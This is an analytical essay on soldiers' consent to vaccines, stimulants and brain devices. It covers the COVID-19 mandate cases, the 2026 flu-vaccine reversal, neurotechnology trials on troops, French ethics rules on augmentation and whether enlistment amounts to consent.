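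Under Austin's order, only fully licensed vaccines were to be compulsory. In September 2021, the Pentagon's health office told clinics to treat the emergency doses as if they were the licensed product. Objectors replied that the right to refuse an emergency product depends on its legal status, regardless of its contents. In November, in *Doe v. Austin*, federal judge Allen Winsor in Florida largely agreed with them. He reasoned that a doctor's freedom to substitute one product for the other did not cancel a service member's right to refuse, but he declined to suspend the mandate. Vials labelled Comirnaty, the licensed product, reached the military in mid-2022.

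This was a weaker medical objection than the one to the anthrax vaccine, which critics doubted would work against the threat in question. People could judge whether Pfizer's vaccine was safe regardless of its label. The legal objection was stronger, because Biden had not signed a waiver. Signing one would have settled the matter, but it would have made him personally responsible for compelling troops to use an emergency product.

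### Religious objections in court

About 53,000 service members requested medical or administrative exemptions, including religious ones, according to the Pentagon's web page *COVID-19 Reinstatement*. The chance of approval depended heavily on the reason. In November 2022, a federal appeals court noted that more than 10,000 members of the Air Force had requested religious exemptions and about 135 had received them, all of whom were already planning to leave. The Air Force had granted thousands of exemptions for other reasons, such as allergy, pregnancy or approaching retirement.

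These figures mattered because of the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which allows the government to substantially burden a person's religious practice only if it shows that burdening that particular person furthers a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. The appeals court accepted that the Air Force had good general reasons to vaccinate its members, but found that it had not shown why it could exempt a pregnant airman and not a religious one. The Air Force answered that most medical exemptions were temporary, but that does not explain why nearly every religious request failed, including those from people whose jobs involved little contact with others.

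In January 2022 a Texas judge, Reed O'Connor, called the Navy's process for handling requests for religious exemptions from the vaccine "theater" and barred the Navy from punishing a group of SEALs and other special operations sailors who had objected. In March the Supreme Court let the Navy consider their vaccination status when deciding whom to deploy, but left the rest of his order in place. The result resembles the Navy's consent form for Dexedrine, under which a pilot who refused the drug could lose a mission but could not be punished.

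Courts therefore made the military justify the order as applied to religious objectors, which no court had done for Christopher Washington in the anthrax cases. A sailor who objected only because he distrusted the safety data could not demand that justification. People with several reasons for refusing thus had a strong incentive to lead with the religious one, which made the sincerity of their requests harder to judge.

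The courts never settled whether the mandate violated anyone's religious freedom. Congress passed a law in December 2022 requiring the Pentagon to end the mandate, and Austin rescinded it on 10 January 2023. Judges then began dismissing the cases as moot. Michael Poffenbarger, a first lieutenant in the Air Force Reserve, had received a reprimand and gone onto the inactive list after the Air Force denied his request for a religious exemption. He sought his lost pay and retirement points. On 23 February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case and a related one, *Doster v. Meink*. Kime (2026) explains in *Supreme Court declines COVID vaccine mandate cases* that the lower courts had reasoned that the Pentagon was already letting people return and had since offered back pay. The refusal sets no precedent on the religious freedom question, so a future administration that issues a similar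 order will face much the same arguments.

### How many people lost their careers

The Pentagon has published two totals for troops separated for refusing the vaccine. *COVID-19 Reinstatement* gives about 8,700 involuntary separations. The Department of War's March 2026 announcement, *Department Extends Invitation to Bring Back Troops Separated for Refusing COVID-19 Vaccine*, gives "nearly 8,000" over 500 days. News reports have used 8,200 and 8,400.

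The lower figure may omit cases that the services finished or reclassified after the mandate ended, since the 500 days match the life of the mandate almost exactly. This is a guess, because the Pentagon gives no method for either figure. Reservists and resignations don't explain the gap, since the lower figure includes reservists and both figures cover only involuntary separations. The difference matters little for judging the policy, because on either count the military discharged about one member in 250. Nobody knows how many more avoided the vaccine by leaving when their enlistments ended.

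Nearly half of those discharged were Marines, although the Marine Corps is much smaller than the Army, Navy or Air Force. The timing of the lawsuits probably contributed. O'Connor extended his protection to all the Navy's religious objectors in March 2022, but a judge in Florida didn't issue a similar order for Marines until August.

The penalties were lighter than in the anthrax years in one respect. Congress had barred the services from giving anyone worse than a general discharge under honourable conditions solely for refusing this vaccine, so refusers avoided the bad-conduct discharges that Washington and Kisala received. But a general discharge can disqualify a veteran from the GI Bill, which pays for college, and deter employers.

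### The arguments for and against the mandate

Unlike anthrax, COVID-19 is contagious, which gave commanders a better reason to override an individual's choice. In the spring of 2020, an outbreak had already infected about a quarter of the nearly 4,800 people aboard the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, killed one of them and kept the ship in Guam for weeks. Major Kristen George, whose medical evacuation squadron had to be ready to leave within 72 hours, called vaccination "a readiness issue" in a 2021 Air Force medical news article. George listed anthrax among the vaccines that the military had "normalized", which overstates how well service members had accepted that vaccine over the preceding twenty years.

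Another speaker in the article described getting an email "every single day" about an airman who had died of COVID-19. That cannot have been true of uniformed members for long, because fewer than 100 of some two million service members died in the whole pandemic. But the great majority of those who died had not completed their vaccinations, which is good evidence that the vaccine protected those who took it.

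The low number of deaths also supports the case against the mandate. Most troops are young and fit, so they had less to gain from the vaccine than older people did, and young men faced a particular risk from it. In 2021 military doctors reported 23 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in men who had recently received an mRNA vaccine, the type that Pfizer and Moderna make. The military had given more than 2.8 million doses of these vaccines by then. The doctors found more cases after second doses than they had expected, but all the patients had recovered or were recovering. A young man deciding for himself would want to know about this risk, although it is small and COVID-19 can itself cause myocarditis.

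The argument from contagion weakened over time. In December 2021 about two dozen sailors tested positive on the USS *Milwaukee*, whose entire crew had been vaccinated, and the ship had to stay in port at Guantanamo Bay. Those who fell ill had only mild symptoms, so the vaccine still seemed to prevent serious illness, but it no longer reliably kept a crew free of infection. The Pentagon never required boosters, and it did not accept a previous infection as a substitute for vaccination. By late 2022 an unvaccinated sailor who had caught the virus a month earlier did not comply with the order, even though he may well have been less likely to infect his shipmates than a compliant sailor whose last dose was eighteen months old.

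Danielle Runyan, a lawyer who represented some of the Navy SEALs, objected in testimony to a House committee that the mandate stayed in force long after all the other executive branch mandates had been overturned (Runyan, 2023). This is overstated, because the federal requirement for health workers outlasted the military one. But a court had blocked the mandate for ordinary federal employees in January 2022, a year before Austin rescinded his.

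The case for compulsion was therefore much stronger in August 2021 than in the autumn of 2022, when the services were still discharging people. An order that depends on evidence about a changing virus needs a date by which someone has to justify it again. The FDA's waivers in the Gulf War expired after a year at most, but Austin's order had no expiry date.

### Back pay and the offers to return

In 2023 the services wrote to the people they had discharged to say they could apply to rejoin, but without back pay. Baldor (2025), in *Thousands of soldiers were discharged for refusing the COVID vaccine*, reports how many did.

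| Service | Discharged | Rejoined after the 2023 letters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps | 3,748 | 25 | 0.7% |
| Army | 1,903 | 73 | 3.8% |
| Navy | 1,878 | 2 | 0.1% |
| Air Force | 671 | 13 | 1.9% |
| Total | 8,200 | 113 | 1.4% |

President Trump improved the offer with an executive order on 27 January 2025. People discharged solely for refusing the vaccine can return with back pay, and the services will correct their records to show that they never left. People who left voluntarily can also return if they state in writing that they left to avoid the vaccine, but Baldor reports that they get no back pay.

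The back pay covers basic pay, allowances for housing and food, and health benefits, but the Pentagon subtracts whatever the person has received since leaving the military in civilian wages, medical benefits and veterans' disability compensation. A sergeant who would have received $60,000 a year but instead earned $55,000 driving a truck would be owed $5,000 for each year away, before the other deductions. Someone who found a better-paid job would be owed nothing. Compensation for lost earnings usually works this way, but it leaves out the disruption, the lost promotions and the stigma.

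Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later extended the deadline for returning from April 2026 to 1 April 2027 and cut the service that most returning members owe from four years to two. *230 troops discharged for refusing COVID-19 vaccine have rejoined, Pentagon says* (Kime, 2026) reports that just over 230 people had rejoined by July 2026 and more than 600 others had expressed interest. Those who rejoined amount to less than 3% of those discharged, whichever published total is used. The true share could be lower, since the 230 may include people who left voluntarily.

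The small number of returns is weak evidence of how people felt about the discharges. Supporters of the mandate could cite it to argue that the discharges mattered little to them, and opponents to argue that the military had lost their trust, but it also has more ordinary explanations. By 2025 most of these people had been civilians for two or three years. They had jobs and perhaps children in school, and some could no longer meet the fitness standards. Many would have left by then anyway, because most people who enlist do not stay for a full career. The process has also been slow. *Trump promised redemption for troops who refused COVID shots* (Rosenbaum, 2026) found people still waiting more than a year after the executive order.

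The gap between the services is another reason for caution. The Army's refusers were about 36 times as likely as the Navy's to accept the 2023 offer, and it is hard to believe that they missed military life that much more. Differences in recruiters, available jobs and the effort each service put into finding people presumably explain some of it.

The low return rate shows that an offer of reinstatement several years later restores very few careers, even when it includes money. A service member deciding whether to refuse an order should expect the consequences to last, even if the government later decides that the order was wrong.

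People who do not want to return can still ask a review board to upgrade their discharge. Since September 2023, the boards have had guidance that they should normally grant these requests. In December 2025, Hegseth told the services to review the records themselves and correct them where appropriate. These corrections help many more people than reinstatement can, because they don't require anyone to give up a civilian job.

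### The reviews

Hegseth has also commissioned a review of the mandate from the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that studies how government agencies are run. In July 2026 the Pentagon announced a second, internal review of decisions made from January 2020 to January 2023 and said it would publish the results (Prokerala, *Pentagon reviews Covid vaccine mandate, orders public release of initial report*, 2026). Neither review appears to have produced a report by early December 2026.

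The internal review is unlikely to settle whether the mandate was justified, because it starts from the position that there should be no more mandates. Anthony Tata, the official setting it up, said that "members of the affected community" would lead it and that it would help to create "permanent safeguards against future mandates", according to Army Times' *Panel to study Pentagon’s COVID vaccine mandate, troops dismissal* (2026). The documents that Hegseth has promised to declassify may be more useful. They could show what commanders knew in 2022 about the vaccine's fading protection against infection, and whether anyone proposed ending the mandate earlier.

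### Making the flu vaccine voluntary

On 21 April 2026, Hegseth announced that the annual flu vaccine would be voluntary for all service members and the Pentagon's civilian staff. Until then, a sailor who refused it was disobeying a lawful order and could be punished under U.S. Navy rules. Hegseth called the old requirement "overly broad and not rational" and said the change would give troops "medical autonomy" without threatening readiness (BMJ's *US scraps mandatory flu jabs for soldiers*). In a video, he told troops that "your body, your faith and your convictions are not negotiable" (KSL's *Why is the Navy walking back Pentagon's 'flu shots not required' policy?* (2026)).

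Taken literally, that principle would rule out every compulsory vaccine and much else that armies do to soldiers' bodies. But the memo that implemented the decision, the Department of War's *Updated Guidance on Influenza Vaccination* (2026), applied only to influenza and gave the services 15 days to request exceptions.

Public health experts objected at once. In Scientific American's *Hegseth says U.S. military no longer requires flu vaccination* (2026), the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm said he could not understand the decision "if troop readiness was important". Richard Ricciardi, a nursing professor who spent more than thirty years in the Army, said that troops live in close quarters, where influenza spreads quickly. The article also cites an official estimate that the vaccine saved about 12,000 American lives in the 2024–25 season. This estimate is weaker evidence of the vaccine's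 value to soldiers than Ricciardi's point about crowding, because influenza mostly kills old people.

A flu outbreak soon followed at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas, where the Air Force trains its recruits. By 24 June, there had been 275 confirmed cases in about three weeks. A source told the Associated Press that only 40% of new trainees had chosen the flu vaccine once it became optional (ABC News, *Pentagon restores mandatory flu shots for all recruits*, 2026). One trainee died on 16 June. A local congressman attributed the death to influenza, but NOTUS's *Military Changes Voluntary Flu Vaccine Guidance After Boot Camp Outbreak* describes the cause as unclear.

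The new policy may well have made the outbreak worse, but it is unclear whether the policy caused it. The published reports do not give the vaccination status of those who fell ill, and the vaccine often fails to prevent infection. Arnold Monto, an influenza expert at the University of Michigan, called the outbreak "not unusually concerning" and said summer outbreaks happen on military bases. He also said vaccination is especially necessary where people live in groups.

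The recruits behind the 40% figure were in their first days of boot camp and had about as little power as anyone in the armed forces. Most still refused, just after the head of the department had publicly told them they could. Rank can evidently make refusal easier as well as harder, depending on what senior leaders say.

In June the Pentagon granted exceptions to the Army, the Navy and Marine Corps, the Air Force and Space Force, and two defence agencies, and all recruits again had to take the vaccine. An official told the Associated Press that the timing was a coincidence, which the record partly supports. The services had to submit their requests by early May, before the outbreak. Air Force Medical Service's *The AFMS Pulse* (2026) dates the approval of the Air Force's exception to 11 June, five days before the trainee died but about a week after the outbreak began.

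The exceptions apply well beyond boot camp. The U.S. Navy's *2026-2027 Navy Influenza Vaccination and Reporting Policy* (2026) covers instructors, health workers who see patients, sailors deploying to places that require the vaccine, and civilian childcare staff. The Army planned to add first responders and prison staff, according to HealthDay's *Air Force outbreak grows as military reinstates flu shot rule for recruits*. In October the Air Force restored the annual vaccine as a "readiness requirement" for selected military and civilian personnel (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force again requires flu vaccine for select personnel*).

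The vaccine remains voluntary for everyone else, so the new policy is more selective than either the old rule or Hegseth's speech. It requires vaccination where an infected person is most likely to harm others, and it keeps medical and religious exemptions. The U.S. Marine Corps' *2026-27 Influenza Vaccine Guidance for Active and Reserve Components* (2026) requires every active-duty Marine in the listed groups to have the vaccine or an approved exemption by 15 December 2026.

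## Brain stimulation and brain–computer interfaces for soldiers

Brain devices are still experimental, and no armed force is publicly known to have ordered healthy troops to use one, unlike the familiar flu vaccine, which armed forces have long ordered their members to take. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the military use of such devices as "still in its very early stages", with much of the research confined to laboratories in a few countries (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025). In July 2026, *The Brain as a Battlefield* still placed military devices behind civilian ones and described it as unclear whether their benefits would outweigh their drawbacks (Rickli, Knappe and colleagues, 2026).

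These devices therefore have no history of compulsory use. But researchers are already testing some of them on soldiers, and a French committee has proposed conditions under which an army could override a soldier's refusal.

### How the devices work

Transcranial electrical stimulation sends a weak current, usually between 0.5 and 3 milliamps, through electrodes on the scalp. Some of the current passes through the skull and slightly changes the voltage across the membranes of brain cells, making them more or less likely to fire. The usual explanation of the direct-current version is that the positive electrode excites nearby tissue and the negative one quietens it, although recent experiments suggest the effects are less predictable. Alternating current is meant to influence the brain's natural rhythms. A related method stimulates the vagus nerve through the skin of the ear or neck.

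Electroencephalography (EEG) only records the brain's electrical activity, using electrodes on the head. Software searches the recording for patterns that go with, for example, fading attention. In neurofeedback, the wearer sees the results and tries to change them.

A brain–computer interface connects brain activity to a machine. A one-way interface might turn signals from the brain into commands for an artificial arm, while a two-way interface also sends signals back. Its electrodes can sit on the scalp, in a blood vessel near the brain or in the brain itself. Implants give more precise readings but require surgery. In a closed-loop device, a computer repeatedly reads the brain's activity and adjusts the stimulation, without anyone approving each change.

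| Technology | Military status in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Electrical stimulation through the skin | Small trials with military participants |
| EEG monitoring | Air Force research; a consumer version is on sale |
| Implants for injury or disease | Clinical trials, some with Pentagon money |
| Interfaces for controlling drones or speeding up decisions | Laboratory research and proposals |
| Implants that let commanders influence a soldier's behaviour | Speculation |

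### Stimulation trials with soldiers

Most of the evidence on healthy troops concerns electrical stimulation. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reviews eleven experiments published since 2019 that used military personnel or military tasks. Most of the reviewers work for defence laboratories in Australia, Britain and the United States, which makes their lukewarm conclusion more persuasive.

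In one experiment, 74 Australian soldiers looked for threats in a military version of a visual detection task. Some received a 2-milliamp current over one of two brain areas, and others received a sham treatment. The current did not significantly improve their performance, although earlier experiments with civilians had found a benefit. In another experiment, 74 US military personnel learned to find targets in radar images over three sessions, some by practising recognition and others by learning to scan systematically. Both kinds of training worked, but adding stimulation made no difference.

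The clearest positive results came from much smaller groups. One team, with only eight people in each group, found that stimulation improved performance on a multitasking test. Another reported that twelve Iranian aviators searched images faster and more accurately with stimulation, in a study the reviewers judged to have a high risk of bias. The reviewers thought the simplest explanation for the conflicting results on visual search was that the effects shrink when researchers test more people. Trained soldiers may also already perform close to their best, leaving little room for improvement.

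An earlier review was more encouraging, finding some benefit in 26 of 34 studies of healthy people of military age. Counting positive studies can mislead, because a team that measures several abilities has several chances to find an improvement.

Eight of the eleven newer studies did not report whether anyone had side effects. In the other three, participants mostly described mild tingling, itching or burning, and one participant had a skin lesion that healed within a week. Most participants had a single session, so the studies provide little evidence about the effects of daily use over a long deployment. It is also unknown whether improving one mental ability weakens another, which matters because soldiers need many of them at once.

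A commander would therefore have a weaker case for recommending stimulation than Dexedrine, which clearly kept exhausted pilots flying accurately in a simulator. To brief soldiers honestly, the commander would have to say that the device may well do nothing for them and that nobody knows the effects of long-term use. If nearly everyone in a unit still agreed, that might be a sign that they felt pressured.

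### Effects that the wearer may not notice

Pilots on Dexedrine could usually tell that it was working, but people receiving brain stimulation find this harder to judge. Van der Groen and colleagues cite an early review in which 39% of people who received direct current stimulation reported itching, compared with 33% of those who received sham stimulation. Headaches were slightly more common with the sham.

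This similarity is useful in an experiment because participants cannot easily guess which treatment they have received. Outside an experiment, it means a soldier may be unable to tell whether the device is doing anything, and soldiers cannot complain about effects they don't notice or decide to stop because of them. Someone else has to measure the effects and report them to the soldier, and in the armed forces that person would probably belong to the institution that wants the device used.

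### Headphones that measure attention

The US Air Force is paying for a $1.2 million study of EEG headsets made by Neurable, a start-up that already sells $500 headphones to consumers. Marine Corps Times reports that Neurable's software learns to distinguish brain signals that accompany fast, accurate work from those that accompany distraction. An app suggests a "Brain Break" when the wearer's attention seems to flag. The study will compare brain activity with performance on tasks such as memory tests, with and without sleep deprivation. Neurable's co-founder, Adam Molnar, expected to finish development within two years.

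William Aue, who leads cognitive neuroscience at the Air Force's research laboratory, said that participants "are fully informed about the nature of the work before participating" and that the laboratory anonymises their data. That is a reasonable standard for a study, but a fatigue monitor used on duty cannot be anonymous to whoever receives its warnings, because they have to know who is tired.

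Whether a soldier should agree to wear such a headset therefore depends largely on who sees the result. If only the wearer does, the headset is little more intrusive than the heart-rate watch Molnar compares it to. If a commander sees it too, the commander gains a new power over the wearer. Under the Navy's rules for stimulants, an aviator could hide some tiredness and decide whether to take the pill. A monitor would expose the tiredness, and the commander could then ground the aviator or press harder for the drug. The monitor could also protect the aviator, because a commander who ordered a fourth long flight would find it harder to deny knowing how exhausted the aviator was.

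Besides fatigue, EEG signals can show signs of epilepsy and mild cognitive impairment, either of which could end a flying career. A soldier who agrees to have their attention measured has not necessarily agreed to be screened for brain disease. Software may also later extract information from stored recordings that nobody could have described to the soldier at the time of consent. Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist at the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, told Marine Corps Times that laboratory algorithms can already narrow down a person's identity from EEG signals. Removing names from the data may therefore protect soldiers only temporarily.

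Pauzauskie also worried that if a unit using neurofeedback comes to expect a certain brain state, superiors might mark down a soldier who cannot learn to produce it, even one who does the job well. Molnar replied that the company does not aim to enforce "neurological conformity". But the Air Force would decide how to use the readings. Four US states protect neural data only through consumer privacy laws, which were not written to control what a military does with its own members' data.

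James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the Pentagon's National Defense University, speaking personally, called for "ongoing, active informed consent" and a right to opt out without penalty, both during and after service. Monitoring may soon involve many more people than the Neurable study. In *Beyond Cognitive Screening*, Giordano (2026) welcomes an announcement that the Pentagon will replace its long-standing computerised test of mental functioning with a "next-generation cognitive monitoring capability". The replacement need not record brain signals, but if it tests people more often than the old system did, commanders could learn much more about a healthy person's mental state from week to week.

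### N3 and closed-loop devices

The best-known attempt to build an interface for healthy troops is Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In May 2019 DARPA announced funding for six teams to develop two-way interfaces that able-bodied service members could use without surgery, perhaps to control groups of drones. Some teams planned devices that would stay entirely outside the head. Others planned to pair headgear with microscopic particles delivered into the body without an operation. Much less is public about what the teams achieved, and there is no public evidence that troops use an N3 device.

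Closed-loop devices with AI are further along in medicine. The Pentagon-backed Medical Technology Enterprise Consortium provided $2 million for a prototype that helps blind people see. The AI estimates from brain signals what the user is trying to look at and converts camera images into signals the brain can interpret. It then compares the two and adjusts the picture. Giordano warned that such a system might adapt in ways that delay an image, omit something or show something false. Christopher Steele, the consortium's chief of strategy, said the device is used only in clinical trials and has guardrails against unsafe adaptation.

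An imperfect picture may be far better than none for a blind patient, but the risk would be harder to justify for a healthy soldier who already sees well. Kamienski argues in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* that closed-loop interfaces could benefit soldiers but may weaken their autonomy and make them reason more like an algorithm. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe a more extreme possibility, in which the machine's input is subconscious and users cannot distinguish it from their own thoughts.

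Nobody has shown this happening to a soldier, but if it did, it would raise two difficulties for consent. The first is that a closed-loop device, unlike a tablet with a fixed dose, may behave differently a month after the soldier agreed to it. This is manageable, since patients accept devices that adjust themselves within limits set by a doctor. A soldier could likewise agree to a range of settings, with new consent required before anyone widens it.

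The second difficulty is more serious. The right to withdraw is valuable because people can judge how a treatment is affecting them, but a device that influences judgement may also influence a soldier's decision about whether to keep it. A sensible safeguard would be to switch the device off at agreed intervals and ask for consent again, although this works only if the device's effects wear off.

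### Wounded special operators as volunteers

The first soldiers to receive brain implants are likely to be patients. In *Wounds and Vulnerabilities*, Gielas urges US Special Operations Command, whose units include the Navy SEALs and Army Special Forces, to support trials of medical brain–computer interfaces for severely wounded members instead of waiting for enhancement devices to mature. Gielas proposes six uses, all voluntary, and argues that volunteers might regain a sense of purpose as well as lost abilities.

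Many special operators need medical treatment because years of repeated deployments left them with brain injuries, chronic pain, lost limbs or depression. Only 6% of service members with severe traumatic brain injuries return to active duty. Special Forces soldiers are unusually determined to go back. One study found that 58% of those who had lost limbs stayed in service, the highest rate of any group.

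Gielas calls this determination a valuable resource that the command should harness, but it is also one reason to doubt that special operators' consent would be free. According to the same article, they belong to a culture that puts the mission first and discourages any show of weakness. They often play down injuries and avoid seeking help because they fear separation from their unit. A volunteer with those habits may fail to report side effects. Someone whose conventional treatment has failed may also see a trial as a last hope and dismiss its risks.

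Inviting a wounded operator to join a trial is an offer and not a threat, however desperate the person is, because declining leaves them no worse off. That would change if the command required operators to join a trial to stay in service, particularly for someone who could return to duty without an implant.

Gielas recommends several explanatory sessions instead of a single signature, and exercises in which volunteers imagine living with the device. These would help with unrealistic hopes but do less about pressure from rank, so it would be wise to have someone outside the volunteer's chain of command run them. Taking part is also time-consuming, since a volunteer who attended three four-hour sessions a week for 40 weeks would spend 480 hours in a year.

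The sponsor's motives are mixed too. *Tip of the Spear, Edge of the Mind* (Gielas, 2025), written for the military's Joint Special Operations University, describes interfaces as a way to amplify operators' existing strengths. A volunteer in a medical trial might reasonably want to know whether the results will also help the command develop enhancements for healthy troops.

### When the trial or the career ends

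Gielas describes a woman with severe epilepsy who received an experimental implant that warned her of seizures. It gave her the confidence to drive and see people. Then the company ran into financial trouble and ended the trial, and surgeons removed the device. Losing it was so painful because it had worked. "It was a part of me," she said, and she described switching it off as the beginning of a period of mourning.

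A soldier could face the same loss on leaving the service. *No Longer “Super”* argues that switching off or removing an enhancement can harm a person's identity and sense of agency, and that the military therefore owes long-term care to those it has enhanced. For soldiers, this harm is a prediction, since there are no enhanced veterans to study. The duty of care is easier to accept, because an institution that puts a device in someone's head for its own purposes should pay for the repairs.

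Gielas raises practical questions that a volunteer should ask before surgery. Could they keep the device after the study? Who would pay for their care, update the software and deal with faults? The safety record so far is encouraging but short. In 12,203 days of use, the BrainGate research group recorded 68 problems related to its implants, six of them serious, or about one serious problem for every five and a half years of use. No participant died or needed the device removed for safety reasons.

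Gielas also reports that the implants work for 872 days on average. This is probably the average time that the group's 14 participants had spent with an implant, since 14 times 872 is almost exactly the total of 12,203 days. That makes it a poor guide to how long a device lasts. At least one stroke patient still had some control of an artificial arm after five years. But special operators typically serve for 14 years, so an implant fitted early in a career could need replacing before its user left the military.

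### What service members think

Very few researchers have asked soldiers about these technologies. In a 2026 review, Hurst, Kashani and Bobier searched three databases and other literature up to October 2025 and found two studies of what military personnel think about non-medical brain–computer interfaces.

In one survey, 332 officers from several countries agreed that anyone considering an implant should know before surgery whether they could keep it after leaving the service. In another study, researchers interviewed 13 special forces operators, who were concerned about pressure from commanders and the security of their data, and insisted on guaranteed maintenance after service.

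Thirteen people are too few to represent special forces, let alone a whole army, and officers are more likely than privates to make the offer. Still, both groups worried about what happens to the implant afterwards. An army could settle that question with a written commitment before it recruits anyone, even if it knows little about the technology's future.

### The French rules on consent

France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, has produced one of the most detailed official statements on enhancing soldiers. The ministry requested the committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* in January 2020 and published it that December, according to IRSEM (2021), a French military research institute. The opinion covers drugs, vaccines and implants over about the next ten years.

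The committee makes consent the general rule but allows "justified exceptions", which someone "at the appropriate level" must formally define. Commanders are to weigh the type of augmentation, its risks, its expected benefit and the circumstances. French soldiers must already accept vaccines and malaria drugs, but substances that alter alertness still require their consent. In a 2011 operation, 37% of the air force pilots took no slow-release caffeine, although they flew at night.

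The French opinion's weak point is that it leaves decisions on exceptions inside the military hierarchy without requiring independent approval. For an unapproved drug, American law reserves that decision for the President. French military doctors can also prescribe substances that regulators have not yet authorised, so a product's unapproved status protects a French soldier less than an American one.

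The committee is much firmer about information. It considers telling soldiers the risks "vital", even when the high command orders an augmentation without their consent. It also wants a record of what each person was told and received, and long-term follow-up as knowledge improves. American veterans of the Gulf War had neither. The committee would forbid any augmentation whose side effects nobody has researched, even for volunteers, and rejects the argument that soldiers who accept the possibility of death must also accept unresearched side effects. It does not say how much research is enough, but a handful of small brain stimulation studies that mostly ignored side effects should not qualify.

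The opinion also identifies social pressure as a risk. Soldiers who decline may feel "implicit coercion" from their team or superiors, and those who accept may come to see those who decline as a hindrance. The committee asks commanders to make sure nobody is excluded from the group. But it also advises that soldiers with the same qualifications and mission should generally be augmented in the same way, with exceptions for those who are medically unfit or cannot tolerate the side effects, but not for those who refuse. Treating everyone alike prevents a division between those who accept and those who refuse, but leaves very little room to refuse. Pfaff proposes sparing soldiers who decline a drug from the same risks as those who take it, which respects their refusal but splits the unit.

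Another principle is that augmentation should not be a reason to cut resources or, "save in exceptional circumstances", to demand longer duty or less rest. This addresses cases like the Gulf War squadron that flew the most hours with the fewest pilots. But commanders are most tempted to overwork their people in wartime, when they can most plausibly call the circumstances exceptional.

Finally, the committee rules out augmenting soldiers' minds in any way that would interfere with their free will when they use their weapons, but it offers no test for this. It lets armies use modafinil, which affects thinking, under its rules. It also classes a brain implant for controlling an armed drone as a method of warfare that lawyers should review, which suggests that it does not consider the implant forbidden in itself. If soldiers cannot distinguish the machine's suggestions from their own thoughts,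 their testimony will not reveal a breach. To enforce the prohibition, an army would have to compare the same soldiers' decisions to fire in a simulator, with the device on and off, before allowing the device in combat.

### What the body barrier leaves out

All these rules apply only to interventions that cross what the committee calls the "body barrier". Implants, vaccines and caffeine tablets cross it, but virtual reality headsets, drone cockpits, digital battle stations and exoskeletons that work without an implant do not. The committee hesitated over neurofeedback but treated it as peripheral, because it is non-invasive and the soldier does it knowingly. The opinion does not mention stimulation through the scalp. The electrodes stay outside the body but the current acts on the brain, so an army could argue that it crosses the barrier or that it does not.

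Under the opinion, which draws the line at the body, a slow-release caffeine tablet triggers the duty to inform and follow up, while an EEG headset worn every day does not. There are good reasons for this distinction. French law already protects the body's integrity, it is usually easy to tell whether something goes inside the body, and a soldier can take off a headset but cannot undo swallowing a tablet. For brain devices, however, the distinction leaves out much of what makes consent difficult. A headset can give a commander a record of someone's attention without entering the body, and software on an ordinary screen can shape what a soldier believes about a target.

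The committee recognized part of this problem. It acknowledged that a soldier's digital surroundings might alter discernment or "the ability to act knowingly", but called such problems "of a different order" and left them for possible later work. It also asked that the opinion be reassessed periodically. It does not appear to have revised the 2020 text, but in April 2022 it issued a separate opinion on combatants' digital environment.

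The committee's later opinion on AI, published on Vie publique as *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, sets out nine principles and twelve recommendations. The committee wants soldiers to learn to recognise when an AI system is failing and to keep the skills they need to fight without one. It also recommends studying how AI affects relations between people over time. None of the principles or recommendations concerns whether a soldier may decline to use AI.

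*Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (February 2026), a joint opinion of France's civilian national ethics committees for health (CCNE) and for digital technology, recommends banning invasive brain devices outside medicine. It also recommends regulating every device that directly stimulates the brain as a medical device, even if it stays outside the skull. Under its proposals, employers who want to monitor staff with neural data would have to consult employee representatives, run trials and compare other solutions. Using such data to hire, promote, punish or dismiss anyone would count as discrimination.

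These proposals base protection on what a device does to people and what others do with the data, so they cover an EEG headset even though it never enters the body. They do not mention the armed forces, and it is unclear whether they would protect a soldier who lost a posting because of a headset's readings.

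## Whether enlistment or an order can take the place of consent

The French committee, the Pentagon and the American military courts all accept that an army may sometimes override a soldier's refusal. The two main justifications are that soldiers agreed in advance by enlisting, or that an order needs no agreement because a refusal would endanger other people. Philosophers and lawyers have debated both since the waivers of consent in the 1991 Gulf War.

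An invented case makes their arguments easier to compare. An army runs supply convoys at night, and its drivers make four serious errors, such as drifting off the road, in every hundred trips. A pill that keeps them alert cuts the number to two. It wears off by morning, and careful trials have found no serious side effects. One driver doesn't want the pill. May the commander order the driver to take it?

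The pill resembles modafinil, which has no clinically significant side effects, according to Goodley, writing for Chatham House. Real soldiers may not have the benefit of careful trials. *Enhancing soldiers*, by de Boisboissel and Revue, includes the recollections of a French general, Christian Thiébault, who took modafinil with his legionnaires in 1990, when it was still experimental.

### The enlistment argument

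People who volunteer for the armed forces know that they will have to obey orders, including dangerous ones, and they agree to this by joining. An order to take a drug is one of those orders, so a volunteer has already consented to the drug and nobody needs to ask again. *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?* (Latheef and Henschke, 2020) quotes the philosopher Ned Dobos, who calls enlistment an "unlimited liability contract" because it sets no limit on the sacrifice that superiors may legitimately order.

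One objection to treating enlistment as consent is that recruits expect to face enemy fire but not to be ordered to take an unapproved drug, and people cannot give informed consent to something they have never heard of. Wolfendale and Clarke reply that this objection would apply equally to existing military practices. Few recruits know that pilots undergo special training to tolerate strong g-forces, or that medical examinations are compulsory, yet the armed forces do not seek fresh consent for either. Also, if consent depended on common knowledge, enough newspaper coverage of compulsory drugs would mean that later recruits had consented to them.

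On this account, recruits consent to a relationship in which the armed forces may use them in whatever ways legitimate military ends require, on the understanding that the armed forces will take reasonable measures to limit the risks. An officer may therefore order subordinates to take an experimental drug that helps to win a war, but may not send them to work on the officer's private farm.

This version allows for the recruits' ignorance, but it makes their agreement conditional on their superiors doing enough to limit the risk. Gulf War troops who took pyridostigmine without the promised information could fairly say that their superiors had not met that condition.

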